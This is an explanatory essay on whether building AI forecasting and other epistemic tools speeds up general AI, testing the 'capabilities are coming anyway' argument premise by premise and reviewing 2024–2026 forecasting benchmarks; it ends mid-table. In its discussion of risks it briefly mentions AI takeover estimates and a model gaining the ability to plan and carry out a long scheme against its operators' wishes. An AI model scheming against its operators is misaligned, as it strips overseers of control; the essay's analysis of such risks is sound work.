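# The argument that AI capabilities are coming anyway, as a defence of building epistemic AI tools

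## Epistemic AI tools and the worry about speeding up AI

Epistemic AI tools are AI systems that help people find out, judge or predict what is true. They include programs that forecast world events, search the scientific literature for evidence, or check arguments for mistakes. Many developers build such tools simply to sell them. A smaller group builds them because it expects very capable AI soon and thinks people with better judgement would handle its arrival more safely. Some people who share that expectation object that this work may speed up AI in general, which would leave less time to prepare. A common reply is that the big AI companies will build the same capabilities regardless, so the added acceleration is negligible.

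### What the tools do

An AI forecaster takes a question about the future, such as whether a particular candidate will win an election, and returns a probability. Most current forecasters use a large language model, a program trained on a huge body of text to produce text. In a typical system, the model searches the news, considers how often similar events have happened before, and gives a probability. It may do this many times and average the answers, because crowds of forecasters usually beat individuals, and according to *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) the same holds for crowds of models. Forecasting an election differs from forecasting next month's electricity demand because there is no tidy series of past data to extend. Election forecasts are still fairly easy to grade, since websites such as Metaculus and Good Judgment Open run tournaments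 that score entrants on their accuracy, and researchers can put the same questions to models.

Elicit is software that finds papers relevant to a user's research question and extracts what they report. Zershaaneh Qureshi (2025), in *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, traces its origin to Ought, a research lab that Jungwon Byun co-founded in 2019 to scale up good reasoning. Ought launched Elicit and later spun it out as a public benefit corporation, a company legally committed to a public purpose.

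RoastMyPost is an example of an argument checker. *Announcing RoastMyPost* (Ozzie Gooen, 2025) describes it as an experimental application for reviewing blog posts and research documents. It splits a post into chunks and runs separate checks on them for false facts, fallacies, bad arithmetic, dead links and doubtful forecasts. To check a fact, it looks up the claim online and has a language model judge it. Gooen warned that the checks raise a significant number of false alarms. The tool can therefore point a human reviewer to possible problems, but it is unsuitable as a public authority on what is true.

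### Why some people build them for safety

Lukas Finnveden states the motive unusually strongly in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how the world might get through the arrival of very advanced AI. Finnveden argues that hardly anyone powerful wants AI systems to seize control from humans, so most of the risk of a takeover comes from "unforced errors" by people who underestimate it. Finnveden's probability of an AI takeover would more than halve if those people were going to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about the danger. This estimate is subjective, and it assumes that these people will hold such beliefs, which no single forecaster or fact checker would bring about.

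Qureshi makes a similar case, noting that institutions ignored climate scientists for decades and responded badly to early warnings about COVID-19. Advanced AI might compress a century of progress into a decade, and institutions would then have to make decisions in months that once took years. Some funders and builders have acted on this reasoning. In 2025 the Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 for twelve weeks of work on such tools. The foundation said the field could be decisive in averting existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. In October 2023, Elicit named stronger epistemics as one of its two main contributions to AI safety.

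The reason to build these tools sooner, rather than just welcome them whenever they come, is differential development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, introduced the idea as "differential technological development". He thought it probably impossible to prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought people could affect how fast different technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. In biology, for instance, they could speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Sandbrink et al. (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, develop a closely related idea and point to low-emission energy as a case where managing the timing of technologies has reduced harm. The strategy requires someone to predict which technology will lower the risk and then shift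 the timing. Sandbrink et al. conclude that both are sometimes possible.

For epistemic AI, this argument implies that a trustworthy forecaster is worth much more before the most dangerous AI systems exist than after. Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt argue in Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that when AI is moving quickly, even a small speed-up could make a protective capability arrive before the danger it addresses. Tools also don't appear as soon as they become possible. Qureshi's example is mRNA vaccines. Researchers had proven the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, but the COVID-19 vaccines that rely on it arrived only in late 2020.

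In his 2002 paper, Bostrom included superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies that differential development should bring early. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that it could help against other risks in the meantime. People who worry about speeding up AI take the opposite view of timing. They see general AI as the dangerous technology, so they count an epistemic tool as differential development only if it brings protection forward by more than it brings the danger forward.

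### How developers make and measure AI models

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts those numbers automatically, a little at a time, until the outputs improve by some measure. The first stage of training, usually the most expensive, uses enormous quantities of text and gives the model broad knowledge and skills. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples to make an existing model better at a particular job. For example, a developer might fine-tune a model on thousands of past forecasting questions and their outcomes.

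A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt argue that benchmarks tend to speed up progress on whatever they measure. Automatic scoring lets developers train a model on the benchmark without a human judge, and published scores give them a target. Scaffolding is ordinary software around a model that feeds it documents, splits a job into steps or has it check its own work. It can improve performance on a task without changing the model's parameters.

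Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are the companies that train the most capable models. They mostly keep the parameters of their best models private and sell access over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, so anyone can run or fine-tune it. A small team building an epistemic tool will rarely train a model from scratch and will instead rent a frontier developer's model or download an open-weight one. Gooen built RoastMyPost mainly on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

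As of December 2026, the strongest models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that train them. The largest technology companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, much of it on chips and data centres.

### The acceleration concern

The worry about epistemic tools is a claim about cause and effect, with four steps:

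1. Work on a tool yields something that other people can use: a technique, a dataset or an impressive demonstration.
2. Other developers use it to improve general models.
3. Some dangerous capability, such as the ability to plan and carry out a long scheme against the wishes of a model's operators, arrives sooner than it would have.
4. Safety researchers, companies and governments have less time to prepare for it.

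Work on AI forecasting could also speed up AI in general. Finnveden recommends, among other ideas, having AI systems write forecasting questions and later look up what happened. Finnveden imagines that eventually some models will write questions about tomorrow's newspaper, others will forecast the answers, and others will read the paper the next day to check them. The purpose is to train and test better forecasters. But if the method works, it will produce an almost unlimited supply of hard reasoning problems with checkable answers, which a frontier developer could also use to train a general model. Once the team publishes the method, it cannot control who does this.

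A demonstration may attract money and talent by showing that something is possible or profitable, even if it shares no method. Qureshi says that work on epistemic tools might add knowledge, hype and investment to AI research at large. A more specific danger is that a system that is excellent at forecasting might help an AI to plan, and Qureshi thinks AI systems that excel at planning could lead to humans losing power.

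The chain can break at any step. A technique takes no time away from preparing for general AI if nobody picks it up, or if it improves only something harmless. In some cases, it is also unclear whether a project would speed up or slow down AI. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) points out that a project can add to the hype but also pull talented people away from other areas of AI, which would slow general progress. For tools on the edge of AI research, such as software that helps parties negotiate, the appendices estimate that the net effect on timing is very small. They raise more concern about tools that automate research, since methods for automating it in one field may carry over to others. A builder of such a tool would have to weigh the benefit of having it earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if general AI came later.

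### Where epistemic and general capabilities overlap

Forecasting draws on general reasoning, which makes the concern stronger than it would be for a self-contained skill like chess. A program that gets better at chess doesn't become better at writing software or designing experiments. Ozzie Gooen, who works on AI forecasting tools at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, wrote in *My Current Claims and Cruxes on LLM Forecasting & Epistemics* (2024) that there is "no clear line" between AI forecasting technology and improvements that make language models better at reasoning in general. To forecast well, a model has to find relevant information, decide how far to trust it, combine considerations that point in different directions and know how uncertain to be. A model that had learned to do this would be a better assistant for nearly any intellectual work, including AI research.

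The boundary isn't firm for scaffolding either. A tool builder could add long-term planning, Gooen's example, with software around a model, but AI developers have also worked on building it into the model itself.

Elicit's other stated contribution to AI safety, besides better epistemics, shows the same overlap in safety research. It is process supervision, which means supervising the steps a model takes to reach an answer and not only the answer itself. People who want trustworthy AI have good reason to want this, because a reader can inspect the steps. It is also a plausible way to make a model reason better about anything. A gain in general capability from safety work is usually called a capability spillover.

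Finnveden faces this problem in a proposal for studying long-range forecasts. Researchers would train a model on nothing from the past 30 or even 300 years, then ask it about events whose outcomes historians already know. For the longer periods there is too little old text, so most of the training data would have to be synthetic (written by other models). Finnveden advises against working on how to train models on synthetic data, because the results would be very useful for AI capabilities in general and capabilities researchers will probably study the topic anyway.

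A good finished tool could also speed up AI if AI companies used it to choose better research directions. Gooen thought this was unlikely to be the net outcome. For that to happen, the companies would have to become much wiser about making AI more powerful without becoming much wiser about making it safe, even for their own benefit, and the outside groups able to restrain them would have to fail to use their own improved judgement. This argument depends more on motives than on technology, and a company under heavy competitive pressure might well understand a risk and take it anyway.

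The overlap is only partial. Finnveden separates AI that helps people understand and predict the world from AI that helps them build new technologies, and gives some reasons why one might advance faster than the other. Builders of technology usually get quick, clear feedback from experiments, and precise mathematical models work well for them. Work on understanding, such as policy analysis or geopolitical strategy, draws on messy evidence from many fields and has to correct for political bias. A method for reasoning well when feedback is poor should therefore help more with understanding than with building technology. Finnveden admits exceptions to each of these differences, and only suspects that the world would be safer if understanding advanced faster than technology.

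Much of the work on an epistemic tool does not change the underlying model's abilities. According to Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics*, the quality of the underlying models used to be the main obstacle, but many useful tools could now run on existing models if someone did the development work. A frontier developer can use little of the work of designing a clearer display of evidence or persuading a ministry to consult forecasts to improve its models, but it can use much more from a team that publishes a new way to train forecasters.

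## The reply stated premise by premise

People often shorten the reply to "it's coming anyway", which is too vague to test. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) gives a fuller version in order to attack it. Conjecture, an AI safety company, describes as dangerous the argument that work on AI capabilities matters little "if others are likely to do the same or similar work shortly after". Its example is the safety researcher Paul Christiano, who had partly defended his own work on training models with human feedback in this way. Even this version leaves out several things that the conclusion depends on. In full, the reply runs:

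1. Frontier developers will build the capability whether or not the project goes ahead.
2. They will do so soon after the project would have.
3. The project supplies little that they lack.
4. It changes little else, such as how much investment and attention AI attracts or what developers behind the frontier can do.
5. It is fair to judge a project by its own marginal effect, meaning the difference it makes when everyone else behaves as they otherwise would.

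Conclusion: the project's acceleration cost is negligible.

A project can have a negligible cost and still be a waste of time. Before anyone should go ahead, they need a further premise:

6. The project's benefits do not vanish under the same counterfactual, that is, when compared with the same world in which frontier developers build the capability anyway.

### What each premise contributes

Premise 1 is about a capability, not a particular technique. If a small team finds a way to make a model's probabilities more accurate, the premise would still be true if a frontier developer got the same accuracy by training a larger model. It assumes that developers want the capability and that no law or agreement stops them. On its own it shows very little, because it doesn't specify when developers would get the capability and would be true even if they took ten years.

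Premise 2 concerns the counterfactual lag, which is the time between a project's result and the date when someone else would have produced it. If the lag is 60 days, others get the technique 60 days early, and that head start can't bring general AI forward by more than about 60 days. The speed-up would normally be much smaller, since progress depends on many other things. Conjecture doubts that lags are reliably short. It argues that markets find good ideas quickly only when many informed people compete to find them, and that before ChatGPT few machine learning researchers worked at the cutting edge or felt much commercial pressure. Competition has grown enormously since then, so the objection is now weaker for capabilities that companies can sell, but it is still a good one for capabilities with no obvious customer.

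Premise 3 could be true because developers already have something as good, or because the project doesn't involve improving models at all. If a developer gains nothing from a project, it doesn't matter when that developer would have built its own version. To deny a direct effect on frontier models, a defender therefore needs only a short lag (premises 1 and 2) or a project that gives developers little (premise 3).

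Neither of these rules out indirect effects, so the reply also needs premise 4. Even if frontier developers learn nothing from a new AI forecaster that beats human experts, investors may read about it and put more money into AI, and a developer a year behind the frontier may copy its published method. Conjecture also worries that small steps taken early can have large consequences later. Premise 4 covers that worry too, because it applies only if the project changes the pace of later progress and not just the date of one result.

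Premise 5 is about how to count a project's effect on when dangerous AI arrives, and no fact about AI companies could settle it. Conjecture objects that if every alignment researcher (someone who works on making AI systems do what people intend) took the same view of their own work, the accelerations would quickly add up. A hundred projects that each bring dangerous AI one day closer might together bring it a hundred days closer, even though each team is right that its own project accounts for only one day.

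### The same counterfactual for costs and benefits

A builder who measures a project's acceleration of AI against a world where the capability is coming anyway has to measure its benefits against that world too. If a frontier developer would have released an equally good forecaster two months later, the project gives the world only two months of better forecasts, unless those forecasts change an important decision.

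Forethought expects market forces to produce valuable AI applications fairly soon after they become possible. It thinks deliberate effort could bring forward the most obviously lucrative or fashionable ones by perhaps only weeks or a few months. Applications that have weaker incentives or are harder to imagine could perhaps be brought forward by many months or even years. Building a lucrative epistemic tool therefore does little harm by accelerating AI capabilities, but also little good, because someone else would probably have built it soon anyway.

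Forethought argues that getting a protective capability a few weeks sooner might be enough to put it ahead of a danger, but having a few weeks less to prepare could also matter a great deal. The builder has to show some asymmetry between this benefit and this harm. The most promising one is that the benefits come from work that developers would otherwise neglect, while they would soon have found any useful technique in the project anyway. Some of Forethought's suggestions for speeding up applications are plausible candidates for neglected work, including better interfaces, a brand that people trust, privacy systems for cautious users, and helping important institutions prepare to adopt a tool. Even these gains may not last, since Forethought also warns that market forces and improving technology can swamp such investments.

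### What "negligible" can mean

A defender of the reply might mean that a project has no effect on when dangerous AI arrives, that the effect is small, or that the project's benefits outweigh the effect. These claims need different evidence, and a defender can easily argue for one and then act as if they had established another.

The claim that a project has no effect on AI timelines is very hard to defend, because even a project that probably won't change them may have a small chance of doing so. If it has a 1% chance of bringing dangerous AI forward by 30 days, its expected speed-up is 0.3 days.

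The claim that the effect is small is easier to believe, but an effect that is small for the whole field can still be large relative to the project that causes it. Suppose a project speeds up AI development by 0.3 days, which is tiny next to the years that development takes. Everyone preparing for advanced AI loses that time. If 5,000 people are doing useful preparation, they lose 1,500 days between them, or about four person-years, which is roughly what a team of two would put into a two-year project. These numbers are only illustrative, and the team's four years might be far more useful than four years of average preparation.

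To test the claim that the benefits outweigh the effect, let *S* be the expected speed-up in days, *c* the harm from losing one day of preparation, and *B* the project's benefit, measured against the same counterfactual. The project is worth doing on these grounds if *B* is greater than *c* × *S*. A large enough benefit can justify a fairly large speed-up, but the project can fail this test even with a tiny speed-up if the benefit would have arrived anyway. Premises 1 to 5 support the project only as reasons to expect a smaller *S*.

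In its March 2025 appendices, Forethought says that applications "peripheral to core AI progress", such as negotiation tools, would have little effect on AI timelines, and that for other applications this effect should be weighed against the other consequences. It thinks the other consequences of a well-chosen peripheral application will very likely matter more than any effect on timelines. It doesn't estimate how much hype would speed AI up or how much the loss of talent would slow it down, so this is a judgement about what seems plausible. But the judgement doesn't depend on the capability coming anyway, because someone can believe that a negotiation tool would teach OpenAI very little without knowing OpenAI's plans.

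Some applications, such as tools that automate research, might have a real effect on timelines. Forethought does not claim that the harm from this is negligible, so it asks builders to weigh that harm against the benefit. It argues that however bad someone thinks faster AI progress would be, the benefits will likely outweigh the harm in some circumstances. It also expects that we will lose more by giving up useful applications as AI does more of the world's important work. Someone who puts a very high value on an extra month of preparation will still approve few projects, and Forethought acknowledges that no single answer is likely to satisfy everyone.

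### What the reply can justify

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher who had worked at DeepMind, wrote in the comments on *Don’t accelerate problems you’re trying to solve* that the argument from what others will do is a claim that a harm is small, and that nobody could reasonably use it to advocate pure capabilities work. For example, a team might want to make general models better at planning, with no safety benefit in mind. If the same work would have happened a month later without the team, that gives the team a reason to think its work will do little harm, but not yet a reason to do it.

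The team could count acceleration as a benefit only if it had an argument that faster progress is good in some way. Conjecture criticises one such argument, that drawing out what current models can already do avoids an overhang, a store of unused capability that might later surprise people. Shah mentioned two others. One is that geopolitics may get worse, so advanced AI had better come sooner. The other is that advanced AI could help with the world's other problems. Someone can reject all three arguments and still make the reply, because it 

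accepts that acceleration is harmful and concerns only how harmful it is.

Conjecture thinks that arguments excusing capabilities work should meet a much higher standard, because money and prestige give people a motive to find them convincing, and any one group can go ahead without the agreement of the rest. Shah answered that these incentives did not match his experience at DeepMind or at CHAI, an academic AI safety centre. Both could be right about the places they knew. A start-up that sells an epistemic tool probably has stronger commercial reasons to believe the reply than an academic group does, so it should be more suspicious of its own judgment.

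### Two projects compared

Suppose one team builds an argument-mapping tool. It uses a rented frontier model to pick out the main claims in a policy report, then diagrams the reasons for and against each one. A second team invents and publishes a new method for training models to reason about questions that have no checkable answer. Both teams hope to help governments make better decisions about AI. Premise 5 raises the same ethical question for both teams, but the two cases differ on the other premises.

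| Premise | Argument-mapping tool | Published training method |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers will build it anyway | Doubtful for the tool, likely for the underlying skill | Likely, because better reasoning helps with most of what they sell |
| 2. They will do so soon | Unclear | Depends on how hard the method is to find |
| 3. The project supplies little they lack | Yes, if it is only software around an existing model | No, if the method works better than theirs |
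| 4. It changes little else | Probably | Doubtful, because developers behind the frontier can use it too |
| 6. The benefits survive | Probably, if nobody else would build the tool | Mostly for the length of the lag |

The argument-mapping tool is the safer project, even though it may not be coming anyway. Frontier developers would learn little from its diagrams and menus, so it doesn't matter much whether they would have designed their own. Their lack of interest even helps the case for building it, because the benefits would not otherwise arrive. The team could still undermine this defence by publishing thousands of users' corrections to faulty maps, since other developers could train on this human feedback on reasoning.

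The second team has to rely on a short lag, which also limits what it can achieve. If frontier developers would have found the method two months later, both the speed-up and the head start in better reasoning are at most about two months. If they would not have found it for five years, the benefit could be large, but so could the acceleration. The team can still argue that the benefits outweigh the harm from acceleration, but it can't show this by saying that the method is coming anyway.

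Real projects can fall between these two. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents benchmarks from the safety organisation Redwood Research and the frontier developer Anthropic. The benchmarks are meant to measure how well models reason where evidence is limited and nobody can check the answer. Part of the motivation is that "selectively" improving such skills might help people reduce the risks of AI in time. The main dataset contains 1,461 arguments against the positions taken in 560 short texts on topics such as philosophy and AI risk. Experts rated the arguments, and a model scores well if its ratings are close to theirs.

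The results give some support to premise 1. Scores on the overall index had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, and the best model in August 2026 scored 73.6 against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Developers were therefore improving this kind of reasoning before the benchmarks came out. Premise 3 is harder to defend. Cooper and colleagues note that current training depends on abundant data and reliable feedback, which this kind of reasoning lacks. But they also found that a model could rate new arguments fairly accurately after seeing the scoring rules and a few rated examples. These automatic ratings were a way to test how well models argue, but a developer might also use them to train models. The team gives out the main dataset only on request, which should slow its spread to other developers. This does less to keep the work from frontier labs, since two of the authors work at Anthropic.

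## Which epistemic capabilities frontier developers already build

Premise 1, that frontier developers will build the capability anyway, could be true of forecasting and false of tools for public debate, so each capability needs its own test. Finnveden advised against working on problems that industry already has huge incentives to solve, such as synthetic data and making agents that can work on longer tasks, out of concern that better-funded companies would soon make such work irrelevant. Looking at industry's incentives also helps to test premise 1, because a company that stands to make a great deal of money from a capability will probably build it without anyone's help.

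### Reasoning

OpenAI released the first version of its o1 model in September 2024. Earlier models could work through a problem step by step if a user asked them to. OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. This taught o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, and its answers improved when it spent more computing time reasoning. OpenAI said o1 solved 83% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the International Mathematical Olympiad, compared with 13% for the earlier GPT-4o. Competitors released similar models within months.

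Two years later, these models can do research mathematics. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five systems ten problems with known solutions of at most 12 pages. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven for $36. ProofCouncil, scaffolding that an academic team had built around the same model, solved nine but cost $1,888. A system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. Outsiders could still improve on the frontier developer's model, but they depended heavily on it.

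The commercial motive is strong because a model that reasons better can do more of the work customers pay for, especially programming. Programming also suits this kind of training, since a computer can run the code and check whether it works. Forethought gives this as one reason coding agents are so good. A small team that improves general reasoning on checkable problems is therefore working on something every frontier developer already wants, so premise 1 very likely holds here.

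### Search and synthesis

A research agent takes a question, searches the web repeatedly, reads what it finds and writes a report with citations. Google launched one in December 2024. OpenAI and Perplexity followed in February 2025, and Anthropic in April 2025. Elicit, a small organisation with safety motives, had part of this capability more than a year before the largest companies. It was already searching the scientific literature for its users in 2023. The largest companies later built agents that handle a much wider range of questions.

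Developers can now buy web research services and build them into their own tools. GreeneiBot2, the bot that won the spring 2026 forecasting tournament on Metaculus, runs several such services in parallel, including Perplexity's deep research and a GPT-5 search, according to its maker, as reported by Metaculus. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of eleven of its own analyses, reports that no single search provider gave bots a consistent advantage over three seasons. Several companies evidently sell search good enough for forecasting bots.

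The agents are also fast. Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, estimates that in half an hour a language model can do research and analysis that would take a skilled human forecaster a week. He works with the forecasting start-up Preseen, whose agent read Amharic election results in files from Ethiopia's electoral board to answer one question. Agents still can't read some web pages that people can, and their citations are often poor. First Proof's reviewers thought only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions cited earlier work adequately, though this was a substantial improvement on previous models.

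### Forecasting against superforecasters

Several papers have claimed that AI matched the best human forecasters on questions about past events. Metaculus distrusts these results because the outcomes can leak into a model's training data or search results. The two main live tests avoid this problem by using questions about events that have not happened yet.

ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. About half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program generates the rest from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The benchmark has mostly reported Brier scores. A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), averaged over all questions.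 Lower scores are better. Someone who gives 80% to an event that happens scores 0.04 on that question, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In October 2025, the best model in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* was GPT-4.5, which scored 0.101 against superforecasters' 0.081 (lower is better). A later update from the institute, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, estimated the gap at 0.017, or about a year of progress, and extrapolated that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026.

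AI systems may have matched superforecasters sooner. In July 2026, Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, a specialist company, and others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which often require judgement about one-off events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) reported that the best AI had still trailed on those questions that spring, scoring about 0.059 against the superforecasters' 0.039 (lower is better).

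The superforecasters were still first overall in July. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* gives their score as 69.3 on the benchmark's newer scale. Epoch AI explains that 100 on this scale is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess. Lightning Rod, which builds specialist forecasting models, came fourth with 67.7.

"Statistically indistinguishable" means only that the data could not rule out equal accuracy. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compares new AI systems with forecasts superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has a stake in the answer, but the institute accepts the point. The original superforecasters and the latest models answered different questions, and the statistical adjustment for question difficulty becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in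 autumn 2026.

*The Copier Line*, a forum post by the pseudonymous Dominus (2026), identifies a different problem with ForecastBench's market questions. The benchmark gives entrants the current market price, so a system can score well by copying it. By 11 August 2026, 442 entrants had done worse than the price, and none had reliably beaten it, including the superforecasters. The market questions are therefore a poor test of how much the superforecasters or Cassi's system add to the information already in the market price, though this doesn't show that the superforecasters are better than Cassi's system.

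### Forecasting against the Metaculus professionals

Metaculus runs a more direct comparison, in which people and bots answer the same questions. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and ten professional forecasters answered 99 of these without the bots seeing their answers. Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other questions, then combined their forecasts into one team forecast and the professionals' forecasts into another. Picking the bots on separate questions makes it less likely that their team just got lucky.

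The table gives the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. Zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

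The latest result comes from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, published on 1 December 2026. The difference between the teams was not statistically significant (p = 0.935). Individual professionals still have an edge. Four of the ten outscored every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Most bots are much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

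The two tests have different weaknesses. ForecastBench has an old human baseline, and each Metaculus season has only about a hundred shared questions. Since the gap was closing on both in 2026, it is reasonable to conclude that the best AI systems are now about as good as top human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months.

### Who made the forecasting gains

Much of the improvement in AI forecasting has come from better general models. Metaculus enters its own simple bots in its forecasting tournaments, giving a general model some news and a prompt that has hardly changed since 2024. Its o1-preview bot came sixth in the last quarter of 2024, its o1 bot came first the next quarter, and its o3 bot came second the quarter after that. Metaculus estimates that these bots have been improving by about 0.9 points a month, mostly because the models themselves have improved.

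Specialists then built on those models. By autumn 2025, 34 of 39 bot makers who answered a Metaculus survey were using a frontier model, and differences in scaffolding began to matter more. The five best scaffolded bots beat a plain version of the model by 5 to 11 points per question, which Metaculus equates to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. In spring 2026, none of Metaculus's simple bots reached the top ten. Cassi's scaffolding, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for current information and filters it, asks several models for forecasts, and has another model study their reasoning before giving a final probability.

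Scaffolding doesn't require a large organisation. Some of the top ten bots in autumn 2025 took less than 40 hours to build, and development time barely correlated with score, although people who spent very little time tended to win nothing. Researchers at universities and start-ups have also fine-tuned small open-weight models on resolved questions. Metaculus says that these methods brought some models close to the previous generation of private ones, but that none of the small models matched the best frontier models of the time. The start-up Mantic did better by further training a larger open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, until it matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Mantic tested it on past questions, which is weaker evidence than a live tournament.

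The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November that general models were only about six months behind the specialists. That makes premise 1 convincing for short-range forecasting. A specialist may reach a given accuracy first, but buyers of ordinary frontier models will probably have it soon afterwards. Specialists publish some of their methods, so general models might have taken longer to reach the same accuracy without them. The steady improvement of Metaculus's simple bots suggests that it wouldn't have taken very much longer.

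Forecasting can also make money. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander describes a forecast that FutureSearch, another start-up, produced for him in five minutes for $8. A team of human superforecasters would have taken weeks and cost thousands of dollars. One founder told Alexander that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, though the founder did not expect to repeat this because the AI had already taken the easy money. Founders have reason to publicise their best results, and some of this may be luck, but the potential profit still gives companies a motive to build better forecasters, including some that they never offer to the public.

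### What companies neglect

**Long-range forecasts.** Developers can train models on short-range forecasts because the outcomes are soon known, but Finnveden expected no such training data for events more than a year away. Finnveden suggested studying forecasts of one to twelve months to learn which kinds of argument tend to be right, then expressing the lessons in a form that people can understand and apply to longer forecasts. Companies have a weaker incentive to do this because customers can't tell for years whether it worked.

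FutureSearch and Preseen sell forecasts. FutureSearch gave a 7% chance that the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, and Preseen gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three could be making the same mistake. Alexander also asked both companies' systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on data centres. They gave 1% and 2.2%, and Alexander doubted that they were reliable on such an unusual question.

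**Forecasts for decisions.** Someone choosing a policy needs to know how the future would differ if they adopted it. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic all offer conditional forecasts, which give the chance of one event if another happens. But AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it in about 2025. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead, because it doesn't show whether one event causes the other. For example, a bad economy might help the opposition win an election and then continue afterwards. A bad economy would then be more likely if the opposition wins, even though the opposition didn't cause it.

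The institute is studying causal forecasts with *Freeciv*, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Companies can sell conditional forecasts without doing this kind of testing, so it is a better candidate for outside work than further small gains in the accuracy of election forecasts. Forecasts of AI itself also need attention. In summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics that year, and AI had solved one by September.

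**Reasoning without checkable answers.** General models are improving at this too, as the scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index showed, but making them excellent at it is difficult. Forethought points out that people are bad at telling whether a conceptual argument clarifies something or is merely satisfying. A company that trains a model on users' approval may therefore make it more persuasive and mistake that for wisdom. Finnveden recommended experiments to find which arguments, and which ways of breaking a question into parts, help people reach the truth when it is hard to verify.

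Safety researchers already work on the related problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows. In Finnveden's example, a developer trains an AI to predict the stock market and it develops powerful ideas about the world, but the developer sees only the predicted share prices. Those might be enough for a trading firm, but they would not be enough for a government that wanted to understand the economy.

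**Provenance tracking.** A provenance tool records where a claim came from and how it changed as people repeated it. Research agents do some of this through citations, which customers want. FutureSearch listed 212 sources for its forecast about colds, but a reader can't tell from such a long list which sources changed the answer. Careful scaffolding can help: seven of ProofCouncil's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with four for GPT-6 Astra.

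Companies have less reason to build records that outsiders can use to compare rival systems. Forethought wants open systems of this kind because people might come to rely on an untrustworthy early tool, which could then be hard to replace with a better one. Finnveden proposed that independent groups publish how often popular AI systems make false statements or tell different audiences contradictory things. A developer could run the same tests, but would have an obvious conflict of interest in publishing the results.

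**Tools for public deliberation** help groups of people find out where they disagree and what they could accept. Google DeepMind researchers published work in 2024 on an AI mediator that drafts statements for a divided group. Turning such a research project into a service that a city council uses every month would take much more work, and it is hard to see who would pay enough to interest a company of that size. So Premise 1 probably holds for the language skills these tools need, but is much less likely to hold for the tools themselves.

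### Development effort as the limit

Forethought said in 2026 that many useful tools could already run on existing models if someone developed them. If so, that would help explain these gaps. Better models would improve the tools, but builders wouldn't have to wait for those models.

This is a judgement from people who want such tools, and Forethought doesn't measure how much effort each would take. Some tools may also not exist because few people want them. The forecasting tournaments give the claim some support, since individuals with a rented model and a few weeks of work have competed with companies. De Neufville thinks the harder problem may now be working out how to use accurate forecasts, which is mostly a matter of design and of working with decision-makers.

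Forethought expects the obstacles to change again as AI does more of the development. Anyone with enough computing power could then build strong tools quickly, and the main limits would be the cost of computing, whether people trust and adopt the tools, and whether anyone can tell good answers from bad ones. Frontier developers have a lot of computing power, so they could build most of the neglected tools if they chose to. Forethought suggests persuading them, governments and large philanthropic funders that these tools are worth building. This would hardly be necessary if commercial incentives were already enough.

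| Capability | Commercial incentive | State in December 2026 | How well premise 1 holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | Very strong, especially from programming | Models solve many research problems in mathematics | Very well |
| Search and synthesis | Strong | Several companies sell research agents; citations remain uneven | Very well |
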